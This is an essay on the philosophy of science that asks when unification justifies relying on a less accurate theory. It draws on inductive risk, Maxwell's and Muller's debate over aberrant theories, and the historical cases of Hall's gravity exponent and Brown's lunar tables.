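# Unified theories against more accurate rivals in high-stakes decisions

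## What it means to prefer a unified theory to a more accurate one

A unified theory covers many different phenomena with the same few laws or causes. Newton's mechanics is the usual example, because a physicist can derive planetary orbits, the fall of a stone and the tides from three laws of motion and a law of gravitation. A disunified theory applies different laws, or separately fitted corrections, to different parts of its domain. Hydraulic engineers, for instance, use one formula for friction in slow, smooth pipe flow and another, taken largely from experiments, for turbulent flow.

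Philosophers and scientists have long counted unification among the merits of a theory, alongside accuracy, consistency and simplicity. These merits often occur together, but sometimes a rival built from separate pieces can match the measurements better than the unified theory does. In pure research this conflict is fairly harmless, since a scientist who backs the wrong theory mostly loses time. It is more serious when somebody has to rely on one of them to design a bridge or cool a reactor, because a wrong prediction can kill people. Whether unification is then a reason to rely on the less accurate theory depends a good deal on what "unified", "accurate" and "rely" mean.

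### What unification is

Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science increases understanding of the world by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given. His main example is the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. From that assumption one can derive the Boyle–Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. If the theory did only this, Friedman argued, it would add nothing to understanding, because physicists would have replaced one brute fact with another. But the same assumption also yields Graham's law of diffusion and, within limits, the amounts of heat that different gases need to warm up, so physicists have one fact to accept instead of three. The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's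 law of falling bodies, so the reduction extends well beyond gases.

The difficulty is in the counting. Anyone can join the Boyle–Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with the word "and" and claim to have a single law, though nobody understands more as a result. Friedman's answer uses the idea of independent acceptability. One law is acceptable independently of another when there are sufficient grounds for accepting it that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting the other. Let K be the set of law-like statements that scientists accept at a given time. A statement is K-atomic if it has no division into two statements that are jointly equivalent to it and are each acceptable independently of it. The K-cardinality of a set of statements is then the smallest number of K-atomic statements equivalent to the set, and a law S reduces a set Δ when adding S brings that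 number down:

K-card(Δ ∪ {S}) < K-card(Δ)

The long conjunction can be split into at least four laws, each with separate evidence, so adding it to the list does not lower the count of laws. The laws of mechanics do lower the count for the set of their independently acceptable consequences. For Friedman, this is why they explain those consequences and the conjunction does not.

Philip Kitcher found technical faults in this definition in 1976, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, and from 1981 he developed an alternative that counts patterns of argument instead of laws. The fullest statement is Kitcher (1989), *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*. An argument pattern is a template consisting of a sequence of sentences with dummy letters in place of some words, instructions for filling in the letters, and a record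 of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. One of Kitcher's template sentences is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where A is a variant of a gene, P is a trait, and "homozygous" means carrying two copies of the variant. Filling in the sickling variant and sickle-cell anaemia gives one conclusion, and other genes give others. A body of derivations is more unified the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it uses, and the more stringent those patterns are, meaning the harder they are for an argument to fit.

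Without a demand for stringency, a collection of unrelated curves would seem highly unified, because the single recipe "fit a curve to the test results and read off the answer" applies to almost any subject. Kitcher offered no general rule for weighing stringency against the number of patterns and the number of conclusions, and he allowed that in some possible cases there may be no fact about which of two systems is more unified.

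Unification in this sense may also fail to track causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection from Eric Barnes: Newton's laws let an astronomer derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, but also their present positions from their future ones. The backward derivations use the same laws and the same kinds of premises, so they look just as unified as the forward ones, yet few people would say that next year's positions explain this year's. One could reply that fundamental physics does not distinguish between the two directions, but Kitcher did not take this option because he wanted to recover ordinary causal judgments from unification.

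Keas (2017), in *Systematizing the theoretical virtues*, distinguishes unification from simplicity. A simpler theory explains the same facts as its rival with less theoretical content, while a more unified theory explains more kinds of facts with the same content. Scope differs from both. Mohammadian (2025), in *Theoretical Virtues, Truth, and the Epistemic Aim of Scientific Theorizing*, defines it as the size of the domain of phenomena that a theory covers, so a handbook of unrelated formulas can have very large scope without being unified. Some lists of merits treat scope and unification as the same, which is a mistake here because such a handbook is the kind of rival being compared with a unified theory.

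Explanatory depth, another merit related to unification, matters for dangerous decisions. Keas, following Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, defines it as the range of changes to a single system under which a theory's generalisations still hold. Galileo's law of free fall holds near the surface of the earth. Newton's theory also covers a fall from a great height, or towards a planet with a different mass and radius. It covers comets and tides as well, but that is unification rather than depth. Someone worried about how a particular dam will behave in an unprecedented flood needs depth, because the dam stays the same while the conditions change. Since Newton's theory has both merits, people can easily credit its unification with reliability that comes from its depth.

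### Three meanings of "more accurate"

A theory's accuracy can be measured by how closely it fits the data in hand or, better, by how well it predicts new data from the same conditions. Suppose an engineer has thirty years of records for a river and fits a formula that gives the peak flow for a given rainfall. A formula with thirty adjustable numbers can pass through all thirty points, but it then reproduces every measurement error and may predict the next year badly. To test prediction, the engineer can fit the formula to twenty of the years and see how well it predicts the other ten. Mohammadian draws a related distinction between empirical fit, which is a theory's conformity with the available data, and predictive power.

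The engineer, however, wants the formula for a spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past a dam, and the spillway matters most in a flood larger than any on record. A third kind of accuracy is therefore how well a theory predicts in the conditions of use, the situations in which the decision will depend on it. The ten years set aside do not measure this, because they come from the same run of ordinary weather as the other twenty. A formula that predicts those ten years very well can still do worse in the great flood than one that predicts them only moderately well.

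The claim that the disunified theory is "more accurate" is incomplete without specifying the data on which its accuracy was measured. If it only fits existing data better, its advantage may come entirely from fitting noise. If it also predicts new ordinary cases better, the advantage is real but may not extend to the conditions in which the theory will be used. If it still does better when both theories are tested in those conditions, it is hard to see how unification could compensate for that to someone whose only concern is to avoid disasters.

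### Believing, pursuing and accepting

Believing a theory means holding that it is true, while pursuing it means spending research effort on it. Researchers can reasonably pursue a theory they are far from believing. When Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, he could point to the matching shapes of the continents and to similar fossils on both sides of an ocean, but he couldn't plausibly explain what could move a continent. In a passage that Keas quotes, Wegener called the question of forces premature and urged geologists to establish the movements first. This was a fair argument for further research, though it would have been a poor one for staking lives on the theory, which nobody had to do.

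Accepting a theory means adopting it as a basis for reasoning or action. Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate when it is right about everything observable in its domain, whether or not it is also right about unobservable things such as electrons. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, stresses that this standard is demanding, because it covers all observable phenomena in the history of the universe, including those no one will ever observe. A perfect fit to the existing data is therefore far from enough, and the great flood counts as much as the thirty years of records. Hricko prefers a weaker standard, on which a theory has to be right only about what people do observe at some time, past, present or future. The two standards differ little for the engineer,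 because people will certainly observe a dam that fails.

L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance is better suited to practical decisions. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), he described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. Acceptance, unlike belief, can be chosen to suit a purpose. A designer who wants a safety margin may accept, for a calculation, that a cable is weaker than she believes it to be.

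Once we distinguish accepting a theory from believing it, unification might be a reason to do one but not the other. Van Fraassen classes explanation as a pragmatic virtue, which bears on a theory's use and gives no reason to think it true. According to Mohammadian, van Fraassen's policy is stricter than that label suggests, because he regards extra explanatory power as undesirable unless it improves empirical adequacy. Something similar seems right for decisions with lives at stake. One formula is easier to learn than forty, and an engineer in a hurry may make fewer slips with it, which should count in its favor. But convenience is a bad reason to rely on the theory with the worse predictions if it makes errors neither fewer nor less serious.

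### The cost of error and the standard of evidence

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that how much evidence a person should demand before relying on a theory depends on ethics. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand a high degree of confirmation for the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of some toxic ingredient, but they can settle for much less for the hypothesis that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the scientists of the Manhattan Project had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable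 chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

Inductive risk is the chance of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, weighted by how severe the harm would be. The definition includes rejection because rejecting a true claim can also harm people. For example, a regulator who wrongly refuses a safe and effective drug leaves patients without treatment.

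Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they could report how probable it is and leave the decision to others. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has thereby accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the problem returns. This is not very convincing, because a person can be 90 per cent confident of rain without having weighed and accepted a further hypothesis about that confidence. Richard Jeffrey took the objector's side in *Valuation and acceptance of scientific hypotheses* (1956). He answered Rudner that the scientist's proper task is to assign probabilities, partly because the same hypothesis will serve in many decisions and how serious a mistake is differs from one to the next. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that the critics had a point, but revives Rudner's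 conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. The dispute is about who makes the value judgment; all parties can agree that whoever finally acts has to weigh how probable an error is and how serious it would be.

Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended Rudner's argument to the choices scientists make under uncertainty long before they accept a final hypothesis. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify slides of rat livers, and different experts classified the same slides differently. Calling a doubtful slide cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, and calling it harmless makes a missed danger more likely, so the consequences of error matter to the classification too. In later work, Douglas argued that values may help settle how much evidence is enough,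 which she called an indirect role, but may not stand in for evidence, as they would if a scientist accepted a claim because it would be nice if it were true.

Douglas had ethical and social values in mind, but her restriction also applies to a preference for unified theories. High stakes do not make that preference more informative. They raise the standard of evidence for whatever claim the decision rests on. That standard applies whether the decision relies on the unified theory or the fitted formula to hold in the great flood, so inductive risk by itself favours neither.

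### A worked example

Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists have no algorithm for trading one merit of a theory against another. He may well be right about science in general, since accuracy and simplicity have no common unit. But when we know the losses a decision could lead to, we can use loss as the unit. For example, two models might each classify a situation as safe or unsafe. Model A has rules fitted separately to different kinds of case, and model U is unified.

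| | Share of cases | Cost of one error | Error rate of A | Error rate of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99% | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| Extreme cases | 1% | 1,000 | 40% | 5% |

By average error rate A is better than U by a factor of more than two:

A: 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%
U: 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 5% = 3.02%

To get the expected loss per case, one multiplies each term by the cost of an error, and the order reverses:

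A: 0.99 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.40 × 1,000 ≈ 4.01
U: 0.99 × 0.03 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 ≈ 0.53

Nearly all of A's expected loss comes from four cases in a thousand. A's greater accuracy in ordinary cases reduces its expected loss by only about 0.02 per case, so the two models break even when A errs in about 5.2 per cent of extreme cases, compared with 5 per cent for U. With the error rates in the table, U has the lower expected loss whenever an extreme error is more than about 5.7 times as harmful as an ordinary one, so the result does not depend on the figure of 1,000.

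The calculation favours the unified model because of its error rates, not because it is unified. If the two models' rates were swapped, so that the patchwork erred in 5 per cent of extreme cases and the unified model in 40, the patchwork would have the lower expected loss. With the original rates, users who can tell beforehand which cases are extreme can reduce the expected loss further, to about 0.51, by using A for the ordinary cases and U for the extreme ones, although that combination is itself a disunified theory. Once people know the error rates in the conditions of use and the losses that errors cause, unification gives them no further reason to prefer a model.

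People often do not know how frequently each model errs in extreme cases. If one case in a hundred is extreme, a test on 100 cases drawn at random has a 37 per cent chance of including none, and a test without any will usually rank A first. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate in extreme cases is below 5.2 per cent, testers would need 57 independent extreme cases without a single error, which means collecting about 5,700 cases in all. This may be feasible where extreme cases can be staged in a laboratory, but it is not feasible for a flood larger than any on record.

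It is still an open question whether unification is evidence about the error rates that nobody has measured. In a later paper on the merits of theories, Douglas gave a reason to think it sometimes could be. Keas reports that she classifies accuracy as one of the minimal criteria, which any acceptable theory must meet, and unifying power as an ideal. She valued unifying power differently depending on whether it describes the theory alone or the theory together with its evidence. A theory that would tie many things together if it were true is convenient to work with, but one that has already accounted for many different measurements has passed tests it could have failed, which may give some assurance about the next test.

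Friedman's notion of independent acceptability helps identify the issue, although he proposed it as part of a theory of understanding and made no claim about reliability. In a patchwork, the rule for extreme cases needs its own grounds, and a thousand successes in ordinary cases may not support it at all. In a unified theory, the same laws yield the predictions for both, so the ordinary successes also bear on the extreme cases. But this is true only if those laws still hold at the extremes, which the ordinary successes cannot establish by themselves.

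## Newton's law of gravity and the altered versions that fitted better

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell, in *Has Science Established that the Cosmos is Physically Comprehensible?*, argues that physicists already trust unified theories in cases nobody has tested. They keep a unified law even though anyone can write down a disunified rival with a better record, and Maxwell concludes from this that they assume nature itself is unified. He thinks everyone who drives over a bridge relies on a similar assumption. Many of his examples are altered versions of Newton's law of gravitation. Astronomers did alter that law to fit their observations better, so readers can compare his account with what they did.

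### Gold spheres

Newton's law states that two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/d², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, d is the distance between them and G is a constant. Maxwell imagines a rival that agrees with Newton except for spheres of pure gold, each heavier than 1,000 tons, moving in a vacuum with their centres no more than 1,000 miles apart. The force between these spheres is Gm₁m₂/d⁴. Nobody has observed such a pair, so every observation that fits Newton's law fits the rival equally well. In another version, gravity switches to an inverse cube law at the start of 2050. A third kind of rival predicts a different result for a familiar experiment if somebody has painted the apparatus purple. The number of such rivals is unlimited because the date, the substance and the result can be chosen freely.

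So far the altered versions only equal Newton's record. To beat it, Maxwell adds laws that experimenters have established by measurement. Almost any accepted theory faces some phenomena that seem to refute it, others within its scope that nobody can predict because the equations are too hard to solve, and others outside its scope. For each of these, one can write an empirical law that describes what happens and add it to the gold-sphere theory. The result predicts everything that Newton's theory gets right, as well as things that it gets wrong or leaves out. If evidence alone decided which theories physicists accept, they ought to prefer this one.

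Physicists would not even consider an altered version of Newton's law that fitted the data better. Maxwell asks us to suppose that they accepted only theories that postulate atoms, although more successful field theories were available. Anyone would conclude that they were assuming the universe contains no fields. By the same reasoning, physicists who accept only unified theories are assuming that all seriously disunified ones are false. Maxwell is arguing against what he calls standard empiricism, the view that scientists may favour simple or unified theories for a time but may not hold any permanent view of what the world is like independently of the evidence.

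The argument depends on a measure of disunity. Friedman and Kitcher counted laws and patterns of argument, whereas Maxwell considers what a theory implies about the world, so rewriting the same theory in clumsier notation makes no difference. A theory that applies N different sets of laws to N different ranges of phenomena is disunified to degree N. Newton's theory has N = 1 and the gold-sphere theory has N = 2. Maxwell also distinguishes eight kinds of disunity, some worse than others. Having laws that change from one place or time to another is a much more serious kind of disunity than having two sorts of particle.

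In his own account of science, aim-oriented empiricism, Maxwell argues that physicists should state the assumption of unity openly so that they can criticise and improve it. *Aim-Oriented Empiricism* arranges scientific knowledge in seven levels, with the evidence at level 1 and the accepted theories at level 2. Level 3 is a fairly specific picture of what the world consists of, which physicists have changed several times, from hard corpuscles that push one another to a unified field and then to quantum strings. Level 4 is physicalism, the claim that some unified theory of everything is true, although nobody has found it yet. The claims become weaker and therefore safer towards the top level, which is only the assumption that people can learn something about their surroundings. In Maxwell's view, physicists should accept a theory when it succeeds empirically and agrees, as far as possible,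 with the levels above it.

### Bridges and the Eiffel Tower

Maxwell (2006), in *Practical Certainty and Cosmological Conjectures*, extended the argument to claims on which people stake their lives, such as that a bridge will not collapse as they drive across it. Nobody steps off the Eiffel Tower expecting to float gently to the ground, yet someone could concoct a theory of gravitation that predicts this and has more empirical success than Newton's or Einstein's. The tower example comes from the philosopher John Worrall, who used it against Karl Popper's view that surviving tests gives no reason to trust a theory. Maxwell answers that people trust a claim when it has passed enough tests and also fits well enough with physicalism, and that the concocted theory fails the second requirement.

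He later gave the example of engineers who use an accepted theory of the strength of steel to choose safe dimensions for a bridge. Any number of rival theories with greater empirical success predict that the same bridge will fall. The engineers ignore them all, seemingly because they think the predictions are false.

This explains where people draw the line between trustworthy claims and speculation, but Maxwell admits that it does not justify the line. To justify it, he would have to show that physicalism is true, which he holds nobody can know. He even denies that anyone can know a room will still exist in a minute, because that would require knowing that no cosmic convulsion is spreading infinitely fast from the other end of the universe. So assuming unity cannot give the engineer certainty. Maxwell claims only that physicalism is the best conjecture of its kind, because research guided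 by it has made more progress than research guided by its rivals.

Maxwell makes a concession in a note to the same essay that matters more for practical decisions. He grants that if a unified theory of everything is true, it implies countless disunified theories that are true as approximations. He says physics should therefore assume that no disunified theory is true unless it can be derived from a true unified one. A table of measured strengths for forty kinds of steel, for example, is disunified, but if physicalism is true, the figures presumably follow, at least roughly, from the unknown theory of everything. The amended assumption therefore gives an engineer no reason to distrust the table unless she can show that the figures do not follow from that theory, which she usually can't do without knowing the theory.

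### Muller's alternative explanations

F. A. Muller's *In Defence of Constructive Empiricism* (2003) grants that scientists dismiss these bizarre rivals, which it calls aberrant theories, but disputes what this shows about their beliefs. The title refers to van Fraassen's view of acceptance. Muller's list of aberrant theories includes one in which gravity disappears in the year 3000 and another in which a marble-sized region has no gravity for a nanosecond at Easter in the year 37. The only theory on the list that is more successful than Newton's adds a special clause to it for pairs of bodies like the Sun and Mercury, so that the orbit turns at exactly the observed rate.

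According to Muller, Maxwell infers a hidden belief from visible behaviour, but the same behaviour can have several explanations. A man may eat because he is hungry, because his doctor told him to, or to prove to his wife that the food is safe. Similarly, scientists might reject aberrant theories because they find them ugly or because the extra clauses make them awkward to apply, and neither reason would require them to assume anything about the universe.

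Muller did not think that these were the most likely explanations. He conjectured that scientists reject aberrant theories because they expect nature not to work that way. If someone explained the matter to them, he thought, they would at least accept unity as a working hypothesis until evidence contradicted it, since research would be slower without it. He also thought that science would be possible without the assumption. If all physicists agreed tomorrow to adopt the theory with the golden spheres, science would carry on as before with a few extra lines in the textbooks. It would become tedious only if they had to meet to choose an aberrant version of every new theory, and the simplest way to avoid those meetings is a rule that everyone adopts the regular version.

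These explanations have different consequences for someone whose life depends on the theory. If physicists reject patchworks out of taste or to save themselves trouble, their habit is no evidence about whether a bridge will hold, even if it helps research. A working hypothesis is more relevant because people drop it when the evidence goes against it, but the first such evidence may come from the bridge itself.

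In his reply, *Muller's Critique of the Argument for Aim-Oriented Empiricism*, Maxwell (2009) complained that Muller had replaced his argument, which concerned only the public methods of science, with one about scientists' private expectations. Maxwell argued that if scientists aim to find out what is true, but follow a method that rejects every theory implying some factual claim F, even when those theories are more successful than the accepted ones, they have implicitly accepted that F is false. The argument requires that the aim be truth, since someone who rejects theories for their ugliness is pursuing something else. Maxwell's bridge example supports him here, because the engineers who ignore a prediction of collapse are surely not doing so to save trouble.

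### Whether evidence could count against unity

Maxwell calls the assumption of unity metaphysical, meaning that no observation could falsify it. Muller disagrees and argues that experience can refute it. If astronomers found two enormous golden spheres and saw them repel each other, Newton's theory would be wrong and the aberrant one would have passed its test. If such discoveries kept occurring, nobody would go on assuming that aberrant theories are false. Muller reasons that anyone who counts the success of regular theories in favour of the assumption must also count their failure against it.

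Maxwell replied by writing the assumption as an infinite conjunction, which states that disunified theory T₁ is false, T₂ is false, and so on. Nobody could verify the assumption without falsifying infinitely many theories, and falsifying it would require verifying one of them, which no finite set of observations can do for a universal law. He allowed that physicists might give up the assumption after a run of successful ad hoc theories, but he does not count this as falsification because the assumption would have clashed with theories rather than with an observation.

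Maxwell is probably right on Popper's strict definition, but this makes little difference to a decision. Both men agree that a run of successful disunified theories could lead scientists to abandon the assumption of unity, and that is enough for an engineer to treat its credibility as depending on experience. In an earlier review, *Maxwell's lonely war*, Muller (2004) had also argued that Maxwell relies on experience more than he admits. Maxwell says physicists should assume unity because science could not succeed without it. But this is a reason to make the assumption only if science can succeed, and the evidence that it can is its past success. Muller concluded that Maxwell was still justifying induction by induction, only less directly.

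If experience does bear on the matter, we should look at what happened when scientists had real disunified rivals to consider. Maxwell took up this question in response to David Miller, a follower of Popper, who objected in *Out of Error* (2006) to Maxwell's claim that science "in effect" assumes unity. Miller wrote that scientific hypotheses never mention God either, but it does not follow that science assumes atheism, and many scientists privately believe in God. In his view, scientists simply leave such hypotheses out of consideration.

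Maxwell replied that the disunified rivals have more empirical success than accepted theories, whereas hypotheses about God have no comparable success. He also argued that Miller was wrong to think that scientists simply exclude disunified theories, because they have taken many of them seriously. Orthodox quantum theory, for example, applies quantum laws to unmeasured systems and some classical physics to the measuring apparatus. Maxwell regards it as severely disunified, yet physicists accepted it. The standard model of particle physics has three separate forces and nearly thirty constants whose values come only from experiment, which bothers physicists but has not led them to discard it.

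This is considerably weaker than the original claim that physicists do not consider disunified theories for a moment. The remaining claim is that physicists generally ignore the most severely disunified theories but will consider milder ones if they succeed well enough. Muller had already raised the case of quantum theory, which physicists accepted even though, on Maxwell's account, they should have rejected it. Maxwell responded by proposing to change the physics.

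Maxwell's other example for Miller was a modified law of gravity that Maurice Lévy proposed in 1890. Lévy combined two older proposed changes to the law of electrical force, applied the combination to gravity, and obtained the observed orbit of Mercury. According to Maxwell, nobody, including Lévy, took it seriously as a rival to Newton's theory.

### An exponent of 2.00000016

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its perihelion, the point nearest the Sun, moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of this motion. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that about 38 arcseconds a century remained unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Simon Newcomb, who directed the American Nautical Almanac Office, later used more observations and raised the figure to 43. At that rate alone, the ellipse would take about three million years to turn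 once.

Asaph Hall's 1894 paper *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* reviewed explanations for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier had proposed an undiscovered planet closer to the Sun, and several observers reported one, but other astronomers could not confirm it. A bulge in the Sun would also have turned the orbit, but measurements showed the Sun to be almost exactly a sphere. A law of force borrowed from electrodynamics explained only a small part of the motion. Hall concluded that no explanation remained, and asked what would happen if gravity did not fall off with exactly the square of the distance.

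The mathematics was already available. Joseph Bertrand had shown in 1873 that if the force varies as rⁿ, where r is the distance, then a planet in a nearly circular orbit travels from its nearest point to its farthest through an angle of about

θ = 180° / √(n + 3)

Under Newton's law, gravity varies with distance to the power n = −2. The angle θ between a planet's nearest and farthest points from the Sun is then exactly 180°, so the planet returns to its nearest point after exactly one revolution. With n = −2.00000016, it travels about a tenth of an arcsecond past a full revolution before reaching that point. Mercury makes about 415 revolutions in a century, so the shift adds up to 43 arcseconds.

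Hall checked that the change would not affect the tilt of the orbit and would alter the relation between the planet's period and its distance by only a few parts in a hundred million. He wanted confirmation of the anomaly itself, which rested on timings of Mercury's passages across the Sun. He also said that if Newton's law were not quite exact, the failure would probably appear first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the Moon.

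Newcomb, the leading maker of astronomical tables, adopted the new exponent within a year. In *The Elements of the Four Inner Planets* (1895), he reviewed the rival explanations and provisionally used Hall's law to set the perihelion motions for his new planetary tables. Almanac offices in the United States and Britain relied on those tables for much of the twentieth century. The altered law is a clear example of an ad hoc correction, because Hall had chosen its one adjustable number to fit one discrepancy.

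By Maxwell's measure, though, Hall's law is fully unified (N = 1), because it gives the same exponent for every pair of bodies in the universe. Muller's version, with its special clause for the Sun and Mercury, would have fitted the same observations with N = 2. The difference mattered because Hall's law also had to hold for the Moon. Under that law, the overshoot in each revolution is the same for every nearly circular orbit, whatever its size. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its perigee, the point of its orbit nearest the Earth, should advance by an extra 139 arcseconds a century, or 1.4 a year.

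In 1894 it was hard to tell whether the Moon's perigee advanced by the extra 1.4 arcseconds a year. The Sun's pull makes it advance by about 40 degrees a year, and theorists had to calculate that effect to about one part in a hundred thousand to detect the difference. The English mathematician Ernest W. Brown reached the necessary precision. According to MacTutor, an online archive of the history of mathematics, he began the systematic work in 1895 and published it in five parts between 1897 and 1908. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), most of his terms were uncertain by no more than a thousandth of an arcsecond. Some terms in Peter Andreas Hansen's older theory were wrong by several tenths of an arcsecond, and a few in Charles-Eugène Delaunay's were wrong by a whole arcsecond.

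In 1903 Brown compared his calculated lunar motions with the observed ones in *On the Verification of the Newtonian Law*. Under an exact inverse-square law, they differed by only about 0.3 arcseconds a year, so the exponent could exceed 2 by no more than about 0.00000004, a quarter of the excess needed to explain Mercury's motion. He concluded that astronomers would have to abandon Hall's assumption for the time being, or find a law that changed gravity near the Sun without affecting the Moon. The evidence against Hall's law was therefore a measurement rather than the ugliness of its exponent. Brown's second option also shows that astronomers could still consider a disunified law.

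General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, gives Mercury the same 43 arcseconds without any number adjusted to fit them. Its predictions for other bodies are quite different from those of Hall's law:

| | Extra advance under Hall's exponent (arcseconds a century) | Extra advance under general relativity (arcseconds a century) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 10 | 3.8 |
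| Mars | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Moon | 139 | about 2 |

In 1915 the planets alone would not have settled the matter in Einstein's favour. Astronomers then put the unexplained advances of the Earth and Mars at 11 and 9 arcseconds a century, both closer to Hall's figures than to Einstein's. Einstein rightly thought these two measurements deserved little weight, because the orbits are so nearly circular that their closest points to the Sun are hard to locate. But anyone who had ranked the two theories by their fit to those measurements would have chosen the wrong one. The Moon gave much stronger evidence against Hall's law, which was wrong there by more than a hundred arcseconds a century.

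### The great empirical term

Brown's own theory had a discrepancy that he could not remove. The Moon had been running ahead of its calculated place for decades at a time and then falling behind it, by amounts thousands of times larger than the uncertainty in most of his terms. Further work on the known gravitational forces was unlikely to account for it. When he published his *Tables of the Motion of the Moon* in 1919 he therefore added a correction to the Moon's longitude that had no theory behind it:

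10.71″ × sin(140.0° T + 240.7°)

where T is the time in centuries from 1900. This is a wave with a period of about 257 years, and astronomers called it the great empirical term. At the Moon's distance 10.71 arcseconds is about 20 kilometres.

The cause was the earth's rotation, which astronomers used to measure time and which is slightly uneven. When the earth runs slow, an observation recorded for noon really takes place a little later, when the Moon has moved on. The Moon moves about half an arcsecond every second, so the whole empirical term corresponds to a clock error of about 20 seconds. Such an error should also make the Sun and planets seem to drift from their calculated places, each in proportion to its speed. An error that shifts the Moon by 10.7 arcseconds should shift the Sun by 0.8 and Mercury, as seen from the Sun, by about 3.3. In 1939 Harold Spencer Jones, the Astronomer Royal,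 showed that the drifts of the Sun, Mercury and Venus matched the Moon's in these proportions. In 1960 the almanac offices changed to a timescale defined by orbital motion and dropped the empirical term.

If Brown had adjusted the law of gravity to absorb the discrepancy, he would have spoiled a law that was accurate enough for the purpose and hidden a fact about the earth. George Smith argues in *Closing the Loop* that this danger explains much of how astronomers used Newton's theory for two centuries. The calculated positions hardly ever all agreed with observation to within the accuracy of the instruments. When they disagreed, astronomers assumed the law and asked what further force or body they had left out, rather than treating the failure as a refutation or altering the law. A proposed source had to account for the discrepancy and also produce other effects that observers could look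 for. Once astronomers had confirmed the source, they added it to the calculation, which usually exposed a smaller discrepancy, and they began again. By the end of the nineteenth century, the predictions for planets and their satellites were good to 2 or 3 arcseconds, about a hundred times better than Kepler's rules allowed.

The same reasoning applies to the uneven clock, although it is not a force. It also suggests another explanation, besides Maxwell's assumption and Muller's two, of why physicists refuse to write corrections into their laws. Physicists use the law to find what they have missed, and they can't do this if they alter it whenever it disagrees with an observation. This is a good reason to pursue a research programme with the unified law, but it doesn't guarantee that the law is right. In Mercury's case the law was wrong, and astronomers who reasoned this way spent decades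 looking for a planet that does not exist.

### Untested additions and measured corrections

Maxwell's more successful rival to Newton's theory adds a clause about gold spheres, which no observations support, and laws for phenomena that Newton's theory misses, which come from measurements. All the rival's extra success comes from the measured laws, so deleting the clause about gold spheres would lose no correct predictions. That would leave Newton's theory with a list of measured corrections. Astronomers such as Newcomb and Brown built such corrections into their tables, but astronomers declined to call the result a fundamental theory.

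Maxwell's argument is therefore strong against untested additions. The data fit Newton's law and the gold-sphere law equally well, so anyone who applies Newton's law to gold spheres is relying on something besides the data. But the assumption they need is much weaker than physicalism. An engineer who looks up the strength of a beam in a table of test results also assumes that the next beam will not behave differently because of the date or the colour of its paint. She needs this assumption whether she uses forty separate formulas or a single law, so it gives her no reason to prefer the single law.

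The argument has little force against measured corrections, because the data distinguish between the theories and leaving out the correction makes the predictions worse. The amended assumption of unity doesn't count against these corrections either, since anyone who believes nature is unified can regard a correction as an approximate consequence of an undiscovered theory. Both discrepancies turned out roughly this way. General relativity yields Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and Newtonian gravity accounts for the Moon's wandering once we allow for the uneven rotation of the earth, which astronomers had used as their clock. However, measurements support a correction only in the cases they cover. Hall's exponent worked for Mercury but failed for the Moon, and Brown's 257-year wave fitted past observations even though the earth's rotation follows no such cycle.

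Almanac makers could accept this because they did not have to choose between the law and the corrections. Starting in 1923, the almanacs of the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Spain used Brown's lunar theory. An American or British almanac then contained planetary positions that Newcomb had computed using Hall's exponent and lunar positions computed from an exact inverse square law plus a sine wave. Such a book would be contradictory as a theory of gravity, but its compilers offered it as a set of predictions. Muller says physicists do much the same when they accept Newton's theory for work that needs only a few correct digits and Einstein's on the scale of the cosmos, and so avoid accepting a contradiction.

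The correction was useful for navigation, though by then not much depended on it. When nineteenth-century sailors used the Moon's position to find Greenwich time, an error of 10.7 arcseconds in their tables would have misplaced a ship by up to five nautical miles at the equator. By 1923 ships had chronometers and radio time signals, and the same error in a sight of the Moon would misplace a ship by less than a fifth of a nautical mile. The sine wave was also easy to check. Observatories regularly compared the Moon with the tables, and the errors grew by a few arcseconds over years, so astronomers would notice a failing fit long before it endangered a ship.

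## Copernicus against Ptolemy: when unification counts as evidence

Maxwell's case for unified theories depends on an assumption about the whole universe. Other philosophers have argued that scientists can do without it, because the same observations may support a unified theory more strongly than a disunified one that fits them equally well. A common example is sixteenth-century astronomers' choice between Ptolemy's system, in which the planets go round the Earth, and Copernicus's, in which they go round the Sun. Neither system predicted much better than the other, so astronomers could not choose between them on accuracy alone.

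### Equal accuracy and an unexplained link to the Sun

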